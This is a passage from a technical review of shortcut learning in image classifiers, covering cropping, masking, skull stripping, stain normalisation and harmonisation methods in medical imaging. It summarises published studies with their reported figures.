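Li and colleagues' remedy, Last Layer Ensemble, trains several final layers on one shared network, each using images altered in one way, such as a swapped background. A small classifier estimates which kind of alteration a new image resembles and weights the final layers accordingly. On UrbanCars, the drops shrank to 2.1 points for the background, 2.7 for the object and 5.9 for both, with 96.7% accuracy on the usual mixture. On ImageNet, the method reduced the effects of the watermark, texture and background at the same time. It doesn't need each image's shortcut to be labeled, but developers must know which kinds of shortcut to expect and how to alter them.

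Later methods have the same dependence. Alavi trained on UrbanCars images in which the benchmark's tools had swapped the background and the co-occurring object, and raised worst-group accuracy from 20.0% to 94.1%. Retraining only the last layer on balanced groups gave 86.9%. When an image generator made the edits instead, worst-group accuracy was 72.0%. Across the benchmarks, only 14% to 43% of the generated edits that passed the automatic check actually changed the type of background. Few hospitals could make exact edits to an X-ray, so the 72.0% result is probably the better guide to medical use.

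Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, report 72.1% for Last Layer Ensemble on UrbanCars and 77.3% for their own method. Their standard classifier reached 47.7%, more than twice Alavi's baseline, so comparing the two papers' results would be misleading.

### What makes a cue easy to learn

Besides a visible object, an easy cue can be a set of spatial frequencies, the coarse and fine patterns that low-pass and high-pass filters separate. In *What do neural networks learn in image classification?*, Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023) generated small images in four classes, one of which contained frequencies from a single band. Networks learned that class first whether the band was the coarsest or the finest. The order of learning depended on how clearly the frequencies distinguished a class. A developer therefore cannot assume that blurring away fine detail will remove the easiest cue.

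The researchers then trained networks on photographs from ten ImageNet categories, found the 5% of frequencies that mattered most for recognising each category, and deleted the rest. The zebra frequencies alone were often enough for ResNet-18, a small network, to label a photograph as a zebra. It still recognised 80% of zebras, compared with 96% in the full images, and it labelled 12% of the other photographs as zebras when they were filtered the same way, up from 0.2%.

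Changing the training method or the network could reduce the problem for one class but worsen it for another. AugMix, an augmentation method that mixes several distorted copies of each image, cut recognition of filtered zebras from 80% to 16% but raised recognition of filtered container ships from 54% to 88%. ResNet-50, a larger network, also recognised only 16% of filtered zebras, but it recognised 54% of filtered airliners, compared with 8% for the smaller network. Another augmentation method, AutoAugment, reduced the figures for both zebras and ships, so improving one class does not always worsen another.

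Stripes are a real property of zebras, but Wang and colleagues argue that the network used them as a shortcut because it ignored the animal's shape. It classified zebra-patterned clothing as a zebra with 99.8% confidence. They also criticise the network for rarely labelling pictures of horses "zebra", which is less convincing because that label would have been wrong. *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?* (2025) gives a clearer sign of harm. ResNet-18 recognised 66% of ordinary photographs of window screens, but 94% after filtering had left only the dominant frequencies, because the rest of the picture had been interfering with recognition.

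The design of the network may matter too. A convolutional network slides small filters across the image, whereas a vision transformer cuts the image into tiles and combines information from all of them. In *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers*, Suhail and Sethi (2025) added a 4×4 white patch to images from four small datasets, and the patch's position indicated the class. All the networks were nearly perfect with the patch and much less accurate without it, with transformers losing the most accuracy and convolutional networks the least. Higher learning rates (larger training steps) increased the dependence on the patch. In a follow-up, *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers (Student Abstract)*, Suhail, Goel and Sethi (2026) added a shortcut based on brightness. Convolutional networks trained at low learning rates resisted the shortcuts best, while transformers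 almost entirely ignored the actual content of the images.

This evidence is too weak to justify choosing a convolutional network, because the planted patch always matched the label, so nothing in training penalised complete reliance on it, and transformers often do poorly on small datasets anyway. Li and colleagues' watermark test favoured the transformer, which lost 8.7 points while a ResNet-50 lost 26.7. Both were trained on ImageNet and were about 76% accurate. *Foveation-Guided Dynamic Token Selection for Robust and Efficient Vision Transformers* (2026) also found that two transformer designs trained on images with a different colour tint for each class differed in how well they recognised untinted images.

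### How a cue spreads inside the network

A cue can also persist within a single prediction. Wang and Lu studied this by running a trained classifier on two versions of an image, one with the cue and one without, such as the same car on an urban and a country background. At a chosen layer, they took the internal features at the cue's location from the second run, put them into the first, and let the network finish its calculation. They repeated this separately at each layer and calculated the withdrawability ratio:

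*W* = (score with cue − score after replacement) / (score with cue − score without cue)

The score is for the class the network originally predicted. For example, it might be 8 with the cue and 3 without. If a replacement at an early layer lowers the score from 8 to 3.5, *W* is 4.5/5 = 0.9, so the replacement has undone most of the cue's effect. If a replacement at a late layer lowers it only to 7.5, *W* is 0.5/5 = 0.1. By that layer, most of the effect comes from features elsewhere in the network's representation of the image.

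Wang and Lu counted a cue as "locked in" when *W* stayed at or below 0.2 for three tested layers in a row. They measured this in a convolutional network and a transformer, on UrbanCars and the bird photographs with land and water backgrounds. Between 86% and 93% of image-cue pairs locked in, typically 57% to 66% of the way through the network. In most of these pairs, the difference between the two runs had spread beyond the cue's location before *W* collapsed, so local replacement still worked for a few layers while the cue was spreading.

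In this experiment, the classifier's weights stayed fixed and the original image contained the cue. If the cue is deleted before the image reaches the network, the network produces the "score without cue". The result therefore does not imply that a cue still affects the score after it has been cropped out. Shortcut learning persists after retraining for different reasons. Either the processed images still contain traces of the confounder, or the new weights use another shortcut. Lock-in matters for correcting a trained classifier by changing its internal computation.

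Wang and Lu trained a module that picks a layer before lock-in and reconstructs the features as they would be without the cue. Averaged over the two network designs, worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars rose from 47.7% to 77.3%, compared with 73.9% when the correction always happened at the same layer. They also erased the cue from the features so that a linear probe could detect it only about as well as by guessing (50.9% accuracy, against 50%). The predictions still kept, on average, 28% of their original distance from the cue-free predictions, so a cue that a probe cannot detect may still affect the decision.

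The point of lock-in depends partly on the method. Replacing a larger region moved lock-in to later layers but did not eliminate it. The networks' design also causes some of the spreading, since deep convolutional features draw on large areas of the image and a transformer combines all its tiles. Wang and Lu never replaced the transformer's summary token, which such networks usually use to produce their answer, so local replacement was bound to fail by the last layer. The method also requires a known cue, a mask of its location and, for training, matched images without the cue. A scanner's effect covers the whole X-ray, so it has no specific location to mask.

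Correcting one UrbanCars shortcut noticeably increased the measured influence of the other in 11.8% of cases, even with the network's weights frozen. The network could not have learned anything new, so both shortcuts must already have been affecting its predictions.

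## Cropping and masking the image

Developers often try to remove confounders from the images before training. This works best when the confounder is in a known place, well away from the part of the image the classifier should use.

Cropping keeps a rectangle around the organ or object and discards the rest. It works well for removing a text label in a corner, an arrow in the margin or an uneven border, but any misleading features inside the rectangle remain. Masking follows the outline of the organ or object instead. A segmentation network predicts which pixels belong to it, and software turns the others black. Masking works better when the misleading background lies close around the object, like the water behind a bird. If the only suspected shortcut is a small object, such as a hospital's metal token, developers can paint over it and keep the rest of the image.

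The usual way to mask a brain scan is skull stripping, which removes the skull, scalp and other tissue around the brain. *A Neural Network Approach to Identify Left–Right Orientation of Anatomical Brain MRI* describes a good use of it for a network that had to detect scans with left and right reversed. Some scans showed a capsule of vitamin E or fish oil that staff placed on the patient's temple as a marker, on the right in one dataset and on the left in another. Stripping away the scalp also removed the capsule.

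### Painting over a marker

Painting over a marker can leave a new marker in its place. Suppose every image from hospital A in the invented two-hospital dataset shows a metal token and no image from hospital B does. If someone paints a black rectangle over each token, only A's images will have rectangles. A rule that labels an image "diseased" if it has a rectangle will still be right on 900 of the 1,000 images.

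The solution is to paint over the same corner in all 1,000 images, whether or not it contains a token. If the tokens vary in position, the rectangles in B's images should vary in the same way.

Inpainting replaces the marker with texture predicted from the surrounding pixels. It looks more natural than a black rectangle, but a network might still detect that the patch is slightly smoother. The repair should therefore also be applied equally to both hospitals' images. Retraining a probe can show whether the hospital is still recognisable.

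### Covering the lungs in COVID-19 X-rays

Early COVID-19 research showed that a network can learn a lot from the edges of a chest X-ray. In *A Critic Evaluation of Methods for COVID-19 Automatic Detection from X-Ray Images*, Maguolo and Nanni (2020) used four public collections, one of which supplied the COVID-19 images for most papers at the time. They resized each X-ray to 360 pixels on its shorter side and blacked out a 300×300 square in the centre, which hid most of the lungs. They then trained a network to recognise which collection each image came from.

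The AUC for telling the COVID-19 collection from each of the other three was between 0.93 and 0.99. A classifier meant to detect COVID-19 could therefore have scored very well on such data by recognising the collection, with hardly any of the lungs visible.

Maguolo and Nanni next tried to make the collections look more alike by evening out the contrast and trimming the top and bottom of each image, in case the network was using the image's proportions. The AUCs were still between 0.92 and 0.97, but the processing reduced the number of COVID-19 images that the network assigned to the right collection from 88 to 59, out of 144.

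Changing the negative test images had a much larger effect. The researchers kept the lungs covered and trained networks to separate COVID-19 images from the rest, but took the negative test images from a collection not used in training. The AUC fell to 0.68, 0.62 or 0.36, depending on the collection. Ideally, it would be near 0.5 when most of the lungs are hidden. The lowest AUC came from a collection of children's X-rays, which looked so different from the negative training images that the network tended to rank them as more likely to show COVID-19 than the actual COVID-19 images.

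Teixeira, Pereira and colleagues did the reverse in *Impact of lung segmentation on the diagnosis and explanation of COVID-19* (2020), keeping only the lungs. They assembled 2,678 X-rays from eight sources and scored their networks with F1, which combines the share of cases a network detects with the share of its positive predictions that are correct. The best F1 for COVID-19 was 0.94 on full images and 0.83 on lung-only images.

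Some of the lost performance had probably come from text printed on the X-rays, which was highlighted in heat maps for the networks trained on full images. Teixeira and colleagues suggest that one of these annotations was "AP Portable", which marks X-rays made with a mobile machine, often because the patient was too ill to stand. Masking is the right way to remove such a label, and the lower score may be a more realistic estimate of how well the networks recognised the disease.

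Masking also made the source of an image harder to recognise, but did not prevent it. For the two main sources, the best average F1 fell from 0.93 to 0.78. Some of the remaining performance may have come from detecting the disease itself, because 418 of the 503 COVID-19 images came from one of these sources and nearly all the normal images came from the other. The researchers also trained and tested on segmented lungs, with COVID-19 images from different sources in each set, and obtained an AUC of about 0.9. But most of the negative images in both the training and test sets came from the same collection, so the networks could still have benefited from recognising it.

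### Hiding the relevant region, or keeping nothing else

In *Mask of Truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025) made the comparison more systematic. They prepared five versions of each of 93,203 chest X-rays from the Spanish PadChest collection: the full image, two with the lungs hidden, and two with only the lungs visible. In each pair, one mask followed the outline of the lungs and the other was a rectangle around them. They trained separate classifiers on each version to detect five conditions.

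When the training and test images were masked the same way, every version worked, with an AUC between 0.85 and 0.93 for fluid around the lungs. Even with a rectangle covering the lungs, the lowest AUC for any condition was 0.74, for pneumonia. A simple model that used only the patient's birth year, sex and the X-ray view reached 0.60 for pneumonia and 0.72 for fluid, so the remaining parts of the images contained predictive information beyond these three details.

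Some of that information could be medical. Fluid collects outside the lungs, and the heart remains visible when the mask follows the lungs' outline. The researchers therefore asked a radiology resident with five years' experience to read a sample of the images. With the lungs hidden, the resident found only 2 of the 35 cases, one of which was an enlarged heart. The sample is small, but the result makes it unlikely that ordinary signs of disease explain most of the classifiers' success.

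Sourget and colleagues also tested the classifier trained on full images on masked ones. For all five conditions, it did better with the lungs removed than with only the lungs visible. When the mask followed the outline exactly, its AUC for three of the conditions was close to or below chance. The classifiers trained on isolated lungs did well, so the lungs must have contained enough information. Either the full-image classifier had relied mainly on something else, or the black surroundings impaired its predictions. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations without retraining.

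The same procedure gave more reassuring results on 1,345 eye photographs from the Chákṣu collection. To diagnose glaucoma, doctors examine the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. The AUC was 0.68 for the full photographs and 0.78 when the outline mask left only the disc visible. With the disc hidden, the AUC fell to 0.58 with the outline mask and 0.44 with the rectangular one. Judging by these figures alone, masking removed distractions and improved the classifier.

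### The outline as a shortcut

The researchers then slightly enlarged the masks in the test images for one class only. The AUC of the classifier trained on isolated discs rose to 1.0 at the smallest enlargement they tried, so it was evidently responding to the size of the visible area. Doctors look at the proportions inside the disc, and a larger disc is not in itself a sign of glaucoma, but a mask that follows the disc makes its size very obvious.

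Wang and Chen (2022), in *Eliminating race-related shortcuts in deep neural networks for chest X-ray analysis*, found that lung shape was an important cue for networks recognising a patient's race. A mask that blacks out everything except the lungs keeps that cue and may sharpen it. A rectangular mask around the lungs hides their detailed outline, but its size and proportions still depend on the patient's body.

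It is harder to tell from Sourget and colleagues' results whether masking helps at a new hospital. On an American collection, the AUC for fluid around the lungs was 0.72 for the classifier trained on full images, 0.67 for the one trained on rectangles and 0.53 for the one trained on lung outlines. But all the external test images were unmasked, so the last two classifiers were tested on a kind of image they had not been trained on. A fairer test would have masked the new hospital's images too.

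### Cropping and the encoding of race

Sutariya and Petersen, in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, applied the same processing to training and test images. They trained networks to detect disease on 34,400 chest X-rays from the Boston collection and tested them on 1,430 others from Boston and 51,627 from Stanford. They compared unprocessed images with three treatments:

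- masking everything outside the lungs, with a margin to preserve nearby signs of disease
- cropping to a rectangle around the lungs
- CLAHE, which evens out contrast in small tiles of the image.

The researchers trained a probe on each network's features to measure how strongly the network encoded race. The table gives the average AUCs over five training runs.

| Processing | Race, Boston | Race, Stanford | Disease, Boston | Disease, Stanford |
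|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.639 | 0.623 | 0.764 | 0.742 |
| Masking | 0.630 | 0.566 | 0.759 | 0.696 |
| Cropping | 0.641 | 0.593 | 0.763 | 0.738 |
| CLAHE | 0.642 | 0.624 | 0.765 | 0.738 |

Cropping gave the best compromise. At Stanford, it lowered the AUC for race by 0.030 and the AUC for disease by only 0.004. The drop for race was several times the variation between training runs. Cropping also takes little compute and needs no record of the patient's race. Masking lowered the AUC for race further, but it lowered the AUC for disease almost as much, so it may have damaged the features in general. CLAHE made little difference to either AUC.

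The benefit did not appear in Boston, where none of the treatments changed the encoding of race much. Sutariya and Petersen do not explain why the two hospitals differ. Fairness followed a similar pattern. Cropping reduced the average gap in diagnostic AUC between racial groups from 0.078 to 0.068 at Stanford, but in Boston the gap rose from 0.033 to 0.035. The Stanford gap was 0.079 with masking and 0.071 with CLAHE. They give no margins of error for these gaps, so the small changes may be due to chance.

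Bias was already low before cropping, perhaps because the researchers had used only frontal X-rays, varied the images during training and taken steps to reduce labelling errors. They note that processing might affect a more basic classifier differently. Their probe also measured only what a diagnostic network had encoded, so it could have missed information about race left in the pixels. A network trained from scratch to recognise race in the cropped images might do much better, since Gichoya and colleagues' networks could recognise it from single patches of an X-ray. The results therefore support cropping as a modest improvement, but not as a way to remove all information about race from the image.

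Sutariya and Petersen suggest inpainting the area outside the lungs in future, instead of blacking it out, since this might avoid the artificial edge.

### When the confounder is inside the region

No crop or mask can remove a confounder that overlaps the organ without also removing part of the organ. Sourget and colleagues found a case in which their classifier used a pacemaker as evidence of an enlarged heart. Pacemakers and their wires usually lie over the lungs and heart in an X-ray, so cropping to the chest keeps them. Painting over them also covers tissue that a doctor might need to see. Blur, noise and contrast are even harder to remove because they affect every pixel that the mask keeps.

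The choice of image can also be a confounder. *Clever Hans effect found in a widely used brain tumour MRI dataset* reports that networks could classify tumours accurately without any information about the tumour. The proposed explanation is that radiologists chose which two-dimensional slice of each scan to include, and their choices differed by tumour type. The slice's position is visible throughout the brain, so masking one part of the image or cropping to it would not remove the confounder.

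### Skull stripping and Alzheimer's disease

Skull stripping often improves the detection of Alzheimer's disease. In *A multi-modal graph-based framework for Alzheimer’s disease detection*, it raised balanced accuracy from 78.2% to 82.0% on MRI scans and from 82.0% to 85.8% on PET scans. According to the paper, accuracy improved because the skull adds irrelevant detail and removing it makes the classifier focus on the brain.

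Tinauer, Heber and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretable brain disease classification and relevance-guided deep learning*, found a similar gain but were less sure of the cause. They used scans of 128 patients and 290 healthy people, all from the same scanner. Skull stripping raised balanced accuracy by about five or six percentage points, whichever way they aligned the scans. Heat maps mostly highlighted the scalp and skull before stripping, but afterwards they mostly highlighted the edge of the brain, where the software had cut.

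A later study by Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues (2025), *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer’s disease classification*, tested what the networks needed from the scans. It used 990 scans of patients and 990 of healthy people, matched by age and sex. The researchers made black-and-white versions by turning everything brighter than a chosen threshold white and the rest black. This removed the shades of grey within the brain but preserved much of its shape. They trained new networks on each version.

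| Version of the scan | Accuracy with skull | Accuracy without skull |
|---|---|---|
| Original greys | 71.1% | 81.6% |
| Black and white, low threshold | 62.5% | 78.1% |
| Black and white, middle threshold | 72.7% | 79.6% |
| Black and white, high threshold | 78.0% | 81.6% |

Networks trained on stripped scans did about as well without the grey levels, so shape was enough. The researchers call this shortcut learning and attribute it to the contours that stripping creates. The evidence that the networks learned a shortcut is weaker than the evidence that shape matters, because Alzheimer's disease shrinks the brain and so its shape contains a real sign of the disease. In the 2022 study, a simple model using only the volumes of the whole brain, the grey matter and the fluid-filled ventricles reached a balanced accuracy of 82.0%. The high-threshold scans also gave 78.0% without stripping, so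 the contours it creates can't be the only reason that simplifying the scans helped.

Brain shape can still mislead a classifier when the scans come from several databases. Dauchelle, Grenier and Sdika showed in *An unexpected confounder* (2024) that networks use brain shape to tell scans from different databases apart, even where shape has no clinical relevance. The researchers removed the effect by warping the scans so that the brains' contours matched. For Alzheimer's disease, such warping might also remove some of the shrinkage that the classifier should detect. It doesn't necessarily remove all the shrinkage, since the 2025 study had already warped its scans to a standard template.

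The 2022 study tried an alternative that leaves the skull in the image. During training, the loss function rewarded the network for keeping its heat map inside the brain. With one method of alignment, balanced accuracy was 86.2%, compared with 79.5% for ordinary training on stripped scans and 74.3% on unstripped ones. The heat maps highlighted tissue deep in the brain instead of its edge. As with the methods that Dembinsky and colleagues tested, better heat maps alone are weak evidence of a better classifier, because the training rewarded them. The accuracy gain is stronger evidence, although the researchers reported accuracy on the same scans they used to select their models.

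### When processing differs between groups

A processing step becomes a confounder if it alters images of patients and healthy people differently. *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays* (2020) describes deliberately planting a shortcut by choosing the processing according to the label. A shortcut can also arise by accident if two hospitals strip their scans with different software and one hospital supplies most of the patients.

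Different masking programs can leave different traces. *Knowledge-Guided Robust MRI Brain Extraction for Diverse Large-Scale Neuroimaging Studies* compared automatic brain masks with hand-drawn ones. One common program, BET, tended to leave tissue in front of the brainstem, while another, BSE, left non-brain tissue in various places in some scans. A classifier could learn to recognise this leftover tissue. *A Structured Review and Quantitative Profiling of Public Brain MRI Datasets* (2025) therefore calls for the same stripping software, thresholds and quality checks across datasets.

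Using the same software is necessary but may not be enough. Tinauer and colleagues' 2022 paper cites evidence that stripping programs can be biased by the group of patients they process. For example, a shrunken brain might cause a program to cut in the wrong place more often. Neither of their studies tested for this bias. The comparison with hand-drawn masks could have done so, but its error maps combined healthy people, people with mild impairment and people with Alzheimer's disease. Separate maps for each group would show whether the errors vary with diagnosis.

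The left–right orientation study avoided the problem by making a reversed copy of each scan before stripping the skull. If the software consistently cut more from one side of the image, it would do so in both the original and the reversed copy, so the network could not use the uneven cut to tell them apart.

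## Normalising colour, intensity and scanner differences

Cropping and masking do not change the brightness, contrast or colour of the organ itself. Normalising adjusts the pixel values, or measurements taken from them, to make images more alike in a chosen respect. Researchers call this harmonisation when the aim is to make data from different scanners or hospitals alike. Each method equalises only certain quantities, so a network can still use the remaining differences to tell the hospitals apart.

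### What the standard methods match

The simplest method scales each image separately by subtracting its average brightness from every pixel and dividing the result by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the pixel values vary. Every image then has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, which removes the differences that arise when a scanner evenly brightens images or stretches their contrast.

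Histogram matching adjusts an image's whole range of brightness by ranking its pixels from darkest to brightest and giving each one the value at the same rank in a reference image. Yang, Shomal-Zadeh and Gholipour (2025), in *Harmonization in Magnetic Resonance Imaging*, warn that unusual values such as bright lesions can distort the result. White Stripe, an alternative for brain scans, rescales each scan by its normal-looking white matter, which may be an unreliable reference in patients whose disease affects the white matter.

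Tissue slides need a method for colour. Laboratories stain thin slices of tissue with two dyes, haematoxylin (blue-purple) and eosin (pink), and the shades vary with the recipe, the staining time and the scanner. Reinhard normalisation matches the average and standard deviation of each colour channel to those of a reference slide. Macenko normalisation tries to separate the dyes first. Schoenpflug, van den Berg and colleagues (2026), in *A protocol for evaluating robustness to H&E staining variation in computational pathology*, use the same separation to simulate different stains. It starts by converting the light intensity *I* at each pixel to an optical density:

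OD = −log(*I* / *I*₀)

*I*₀ is the intensity with no tissue in the way, typically 255. The conversion is useful because the optical densities of overlapping layers of dye add up. If one layer cuts the intensity from 255 to 94, the optical density is 1. A second identical layer cuts the intensity to 35 and raises the optical density to 2. The software then finds the two dye colours that best account for the slide and works out how much of each dye every pixel contains. To normalise the slide, it rescales these amounts and recombines them using the reference slide's dye colours.

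ComBat, which came from gene-expression research, usually adjusts measurements taken from images, such as the thickness of the brain's cortex. It models a measurement *y* from a patient at site *s* as

*y* = *α* + *xβ* + *γ*ₛ + *δ*ₛ*ε*

Here *α* is the overall average, *x* stands for known characteristics such as age and diagnosis, *β* for their effects, and *ε* for random variation. The location effect *γ*ₛ shifts all of a site's measurements up or down, and the scale effect *δ*ₛ spreads them out or squeezes them together. ComBat estimates these quantities and then removes the two site effects:

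harmonised *y* = (*y* − *α* − *xβ* − *γ*ₛ) / *δ*ₛ + *α* + *xβ*

Suppose a patient's age and diagnosis predict a thickness of 2.5 mm, and the site adds 0.2 mm and doubles the random variation. ComBat then adjusts a measurement of 3.1 mm to (3.1 − 2.5 − 0.2) / 2 + 2.5 = 2.7 mm. Estimates of site effects are unreliable for small sites, so ComBat pulls the estimates for each type of measurement towards what is typical for that site across all types.

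### Same average, same variance, different site

Matching the average and the variance can leave two sites perfectly distinguishable. Suppose a measurement at hospital A is always 0 or 2, equally often. At hospital B it is 1 half the time, 1 − √2 (about −0.41) a quarter of the time and 1 + √2 (about 2.41) a quarter of the time. Both averages are 1. The variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean, is also 1 at both:

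A: ½ × 1² + ½ × 1² = 1

B: ½ × 0² + ¼ × (√2)² + ¼ × (√2)² = 1

ComBat would have no location or scale difference to correct. Yet no value occurs at both hospitals, so a single measurement always identifies the hospital. A probe limited to one cut-off would be right at most 62.5% of the time. A probe that can use the distance from 1 would always be right, because that distance is 1 at hospital A and either 0 or 1.41 at hospital B. The same data could therefore look nearly harmonised or not harmonised at all, depending on the probe.

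With the many grey levels of a real scan, histogram matching could remove most of a difference like this one. But it ignores where the values are in the image. The pixel rows 0, 2, 0, 2 and 0, 0, 2, 2 have the same histogram, and a network can easily tell fine stripes from coarse ones.

Sites can also differ in how their measurements relate to each other. The thicknesses of two brain regions might rise and fall together at one hospital but not at another, even after ComBat has equalised each region separately. An extension called CovBat adjusts these relationships too.

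### Recognising the hospital from a tissue slide

Howard, Dolezal and colleagues (2021), in *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy*, tested stain normalisation on The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public collection of tumour samples from many hospitals. They trained networks to recognise which hospital had submitted each slide, using slides from over 3,000 patients with six types of cancer. The average AUC ranged from 0.964 for squamous lung cancer to 0.998 for clear-cell kidney cancer. They then normalised the slides in several ways, including the Reinhard and Macenko methods and conversion to greyscale, and trained new networks each time. The average AUC stayed above 0.85 for every method and cancer.

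By comparison, a network given only clinical variables, such as age, ancestry and tumour stage, predicted the hospital with an average AUC of 0.623. The recorded differences between patients therefore explain little of the result, although a slide may show biological differences that the records omit.

Howard and colleagues also measured the differences between hospitals that remained after normalisation. For breast cancer, normalisation reduced some of the differences in simple colour statistics, such as the average red value. It had very little effect on texture statistics, which describe how neighbouring pixels relate to each other and which differed between hospitals more than any of the colour statistics did.

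Howard and colleagues ran a simulation on 69 breast cancer patients from a single hospital to separate the effects of staining from those of biology. They raised the hue, saturation and brightness of 23 patients' slides by up to 5% and trained networks to identify those patients. The AUC was 1.00 without normalisation and 0.934 with the most effective normalisation method, so none of the methods tested fully removed even this small, purely artificial colour change. The AUC for recognising hospitals fell in a similar way, from which they infer that technical differences are the main reason hospitals are recognisable. The similarity is some evidence for this, but other mixtures of causes could produce the same drop.

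### Keeping each hospital in one fold

Being able to recognise a slide's hospital matters if classifiers use the hospital to predict something else. To test whether they do, Howard and colleagues compared two kinds of cross-validation. In both, they divided the patients into three groups, or folds, and trained on two and tested on the third, repeating this until each fold had been the test set. The ordinary version mixed every hospital's patients across the folds, while the site-separated version kept all of a hospital's patients in one fold, so that no hospital supplied both training and test slides.

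Assigning whole hospitals at random could put most of the patients with a given mutation in one fold. The researchers therefore used an optimisation program to find the assignment that minimises

the sum, over all folds *c* and categories *f*, of (*n*_cf − *N*_f / *k*)²

where *n*_cf is the number of patients of category *f* in fold *c*, *N*_f is the total number in that category, and *k* is the number of folds. The balance was as good as in ordinary cross-validation for 32 of the 58 characteristics they studied, and clearly poor for seven, all in bowel cancer, where fewer hospitals had contributed.

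Keeping the training and test hospitals separate lowered the AUC for the 58 characteristics by 0.069 on average. Of the 56 characteristics that networks could predict under ordinary cross-validation, 51 had a lower AUC and 20 were no longer predictable. For genetic ancestry in breast cancer, the AUC fell from 0.798 to 0.507, so nearly all of the networks' apparent ability to predict it had depended on training with images from the same hospitals. Performance was generally well preserved for characteristics that pathologists can see under a microscope, such as tumour grade.

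Even with stain normalisation, most AUCs fell when training and test images came from different hospitals, but fewer characteristics became unpredictable. The share was 17.5% with Macenko normalisation and 26.8% with Reinhard, compared with 35.7% without either. Howard and colleagues therefore recommend both normalising stains and separating hospitals between training and testing. They caution that this separation can hide a real biological association if it occurs at only one hospital.

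### Large pretrained pathology models

Pathology developers now often train a small classifier on the features that a foundation model, a large pretrained network, computes for each patch of a slide. Foundation models generally outperform earlier methods, but their features still encode which hospital the slide came from.

de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, examined ten such models using 2,000 patches from five centres and five cancer types. For each patch, they found the 50 others with the most similar features. They divided the number of these neighbours with the same cancer type by the number from the same centre, and called the ratio the robustness index. Only one model, Virchow2, scored above 1, at 1.2. The lowest score they highlight, 0.74, belonged to Phikon-v2. A linear probe identified the centre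 from Phikon-v2's features with 99.3% accuracy and the cancer type with 83%.

The centre also caused errors. When a nearest-neighbour classifier got a patch's cancer type wrong, de Jong and colleagues checked which centres the misleading neighbours came from. For Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest ones came from the patch's own centre, compared with the 20% expected by chance.

A neighbour with the same cancer type and the same centre adds one to both counts, which pulls this ratio towards 1. A later benchmark, PathoROB, leaves such neighbours out. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) describes it as covering 28 biological classes from 34 medical centres. Its index is

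SO / (SO + OS)

where SO counts neighbours of the same class from other centres and OS counts neighbours of other classes from the same centre. A PathoROB score of 0.5 is equivalent to a ratio of 1 in the older index. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) cites an evaluation of 20 models by Kömen and colleagues, with scores from 0.463 to 0.877. Models trained on more data tended to score higher. Combining stain normalisation with a statistical correction of the features did not eliminate the drops in performance between centres.

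Stain normalisation weakens the hospital signal in pathology foundation models. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Institution-Specific Bias in Pathology Foundation Models*, used features from three of these models to predict which of 13 institutions had supplied a breast cancer image. Accuracy was 56–74% on the original images and 47–58% on normalised ones. For bowel cancer, normalisation lowered accuracy by about ten percentage points for two models and raised it by one point for the third.

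*Comparing Computational Pathology Foundation Models using Representational Similarity Analysis* (Mishra and Lotter, 2025) found that patches from the same slide had much more similar features than patches from different slides, whereas sharing a disease made little difference. Normalisation reduced the dependence on the slide by 5.5% to 20.5% across six models. Some of the remaining dependence must be biological, because each slide comes from a particular patient's tumour.

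### Where stain normalisation helps

A normalisation method can make a classifier more accurate at other hospitals even if the source hospital can still be identified from the images. Chattoraj, Pratiher and colleagues (2026), in *SemaNorm*, trained small networks to detect tumours on slides from three hospitals and tested them on a hospital not used in development. Accuracy was 78.1% without normalisation, 83.2% with Reinhard, 85.7% with Macenko and 91.6% with their own method, which also penalises changes to the cell nuclei. They chose a type of network for its sensitivity to staining, so the gains for a large pretrained model would probably be smaller.

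Lin and colleagues tested normalisation with the large models on patches of kidney cancer. The table gives the accuracy without normalisation, then with it.

| Test | UNI | Prov-GigaPath | Virchow |
|---|---|---|---|
| New hospitals | 89.7% → 89.2% | 71.6% → 73.0% | 78.1% → 87.9% |
| New hospitals, after training with one class per hospital | 81.6% → 82.6% | 69.0% → 69.1% | 80.1% → 82.0% |
| Same hospitals, with the link between hospital and class reversed | 72.2% → 58.9% | 52.1% → 63.9% | 52.6% → 57.2% |

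Accuracy improved in seven of the nine comparisons, though often by very little. The last row is the most direct test of a shortcut, since a classifier that relies on signs of the hospital will make errors there. In that row, normalisation raised the accuracy of two models but lowered UNI's by 13 points. Perhaps it weakened the signs of disease in UNI's features more than the signs of the hospital. A developer can't assume that a gain with one model will carry over to another.

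Some classifiers hardly depend on the stain. Schoenpflug and colleagues tested 306 classifiers that detect a DNA-repair defect in bowel cancer, nearly all built on large pretrained models without stain normalisation. They recoloured slides from 738 patients to simulate four realistic staining conditions. Each classifier's best and worst AUC across these conditions differed by between 0.007 and 0.079. Because only the staining changed, the test directly measures reliance on colour, but not on the rest of the site signature.

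*Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) notes that stain normalisation does not explicitly address differences in optics, resolution, compression or scanner software. The paper instead fine-tunes a pretrained network on images of the same tissue under many combinations of stain and scanner. Given a patch, the network has to find the one showing the same location among 900 patches that all share a different combination. Recognising the stain or scanner does not help, because it is the same for every candidate.

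This training raised the PathoROB index of all seven models tested, from 0.470 to 0.836 for Phikon-v2 and from 0.861 to 0.909 for Virchow2, with almost no change in how well the features separated the biological classes. The gains may be slightly overstated, because the researchers used the same index to decide when to stop training. A probe could also still recover the centre from features with a high index, since the index depends only on the nearest neighbours.

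### Frozen and retrained probes

Researchers often judge harmonisation by whether a probe can still identify the site an image came from. A frozen probe, trained on the original images and applied unchanged to the harmonised ones, can give the opposite result to a probe retrained on the harmonised images.

Suppose each image from hospital A has an average brightness of 0.8 and each image from hospital B has 0.6. A probe trained on them learns to label images above 0.7 as A. Halving the brightness of every image changes the averages to 0.4 and 0.3. The frozen probe now labels every image as B, and its balanced accuracy drops to 50%, the same as guessing. A retrained probe would move the cut-off to 0.35 and be right every time, because the halving removed no information about the hospital.

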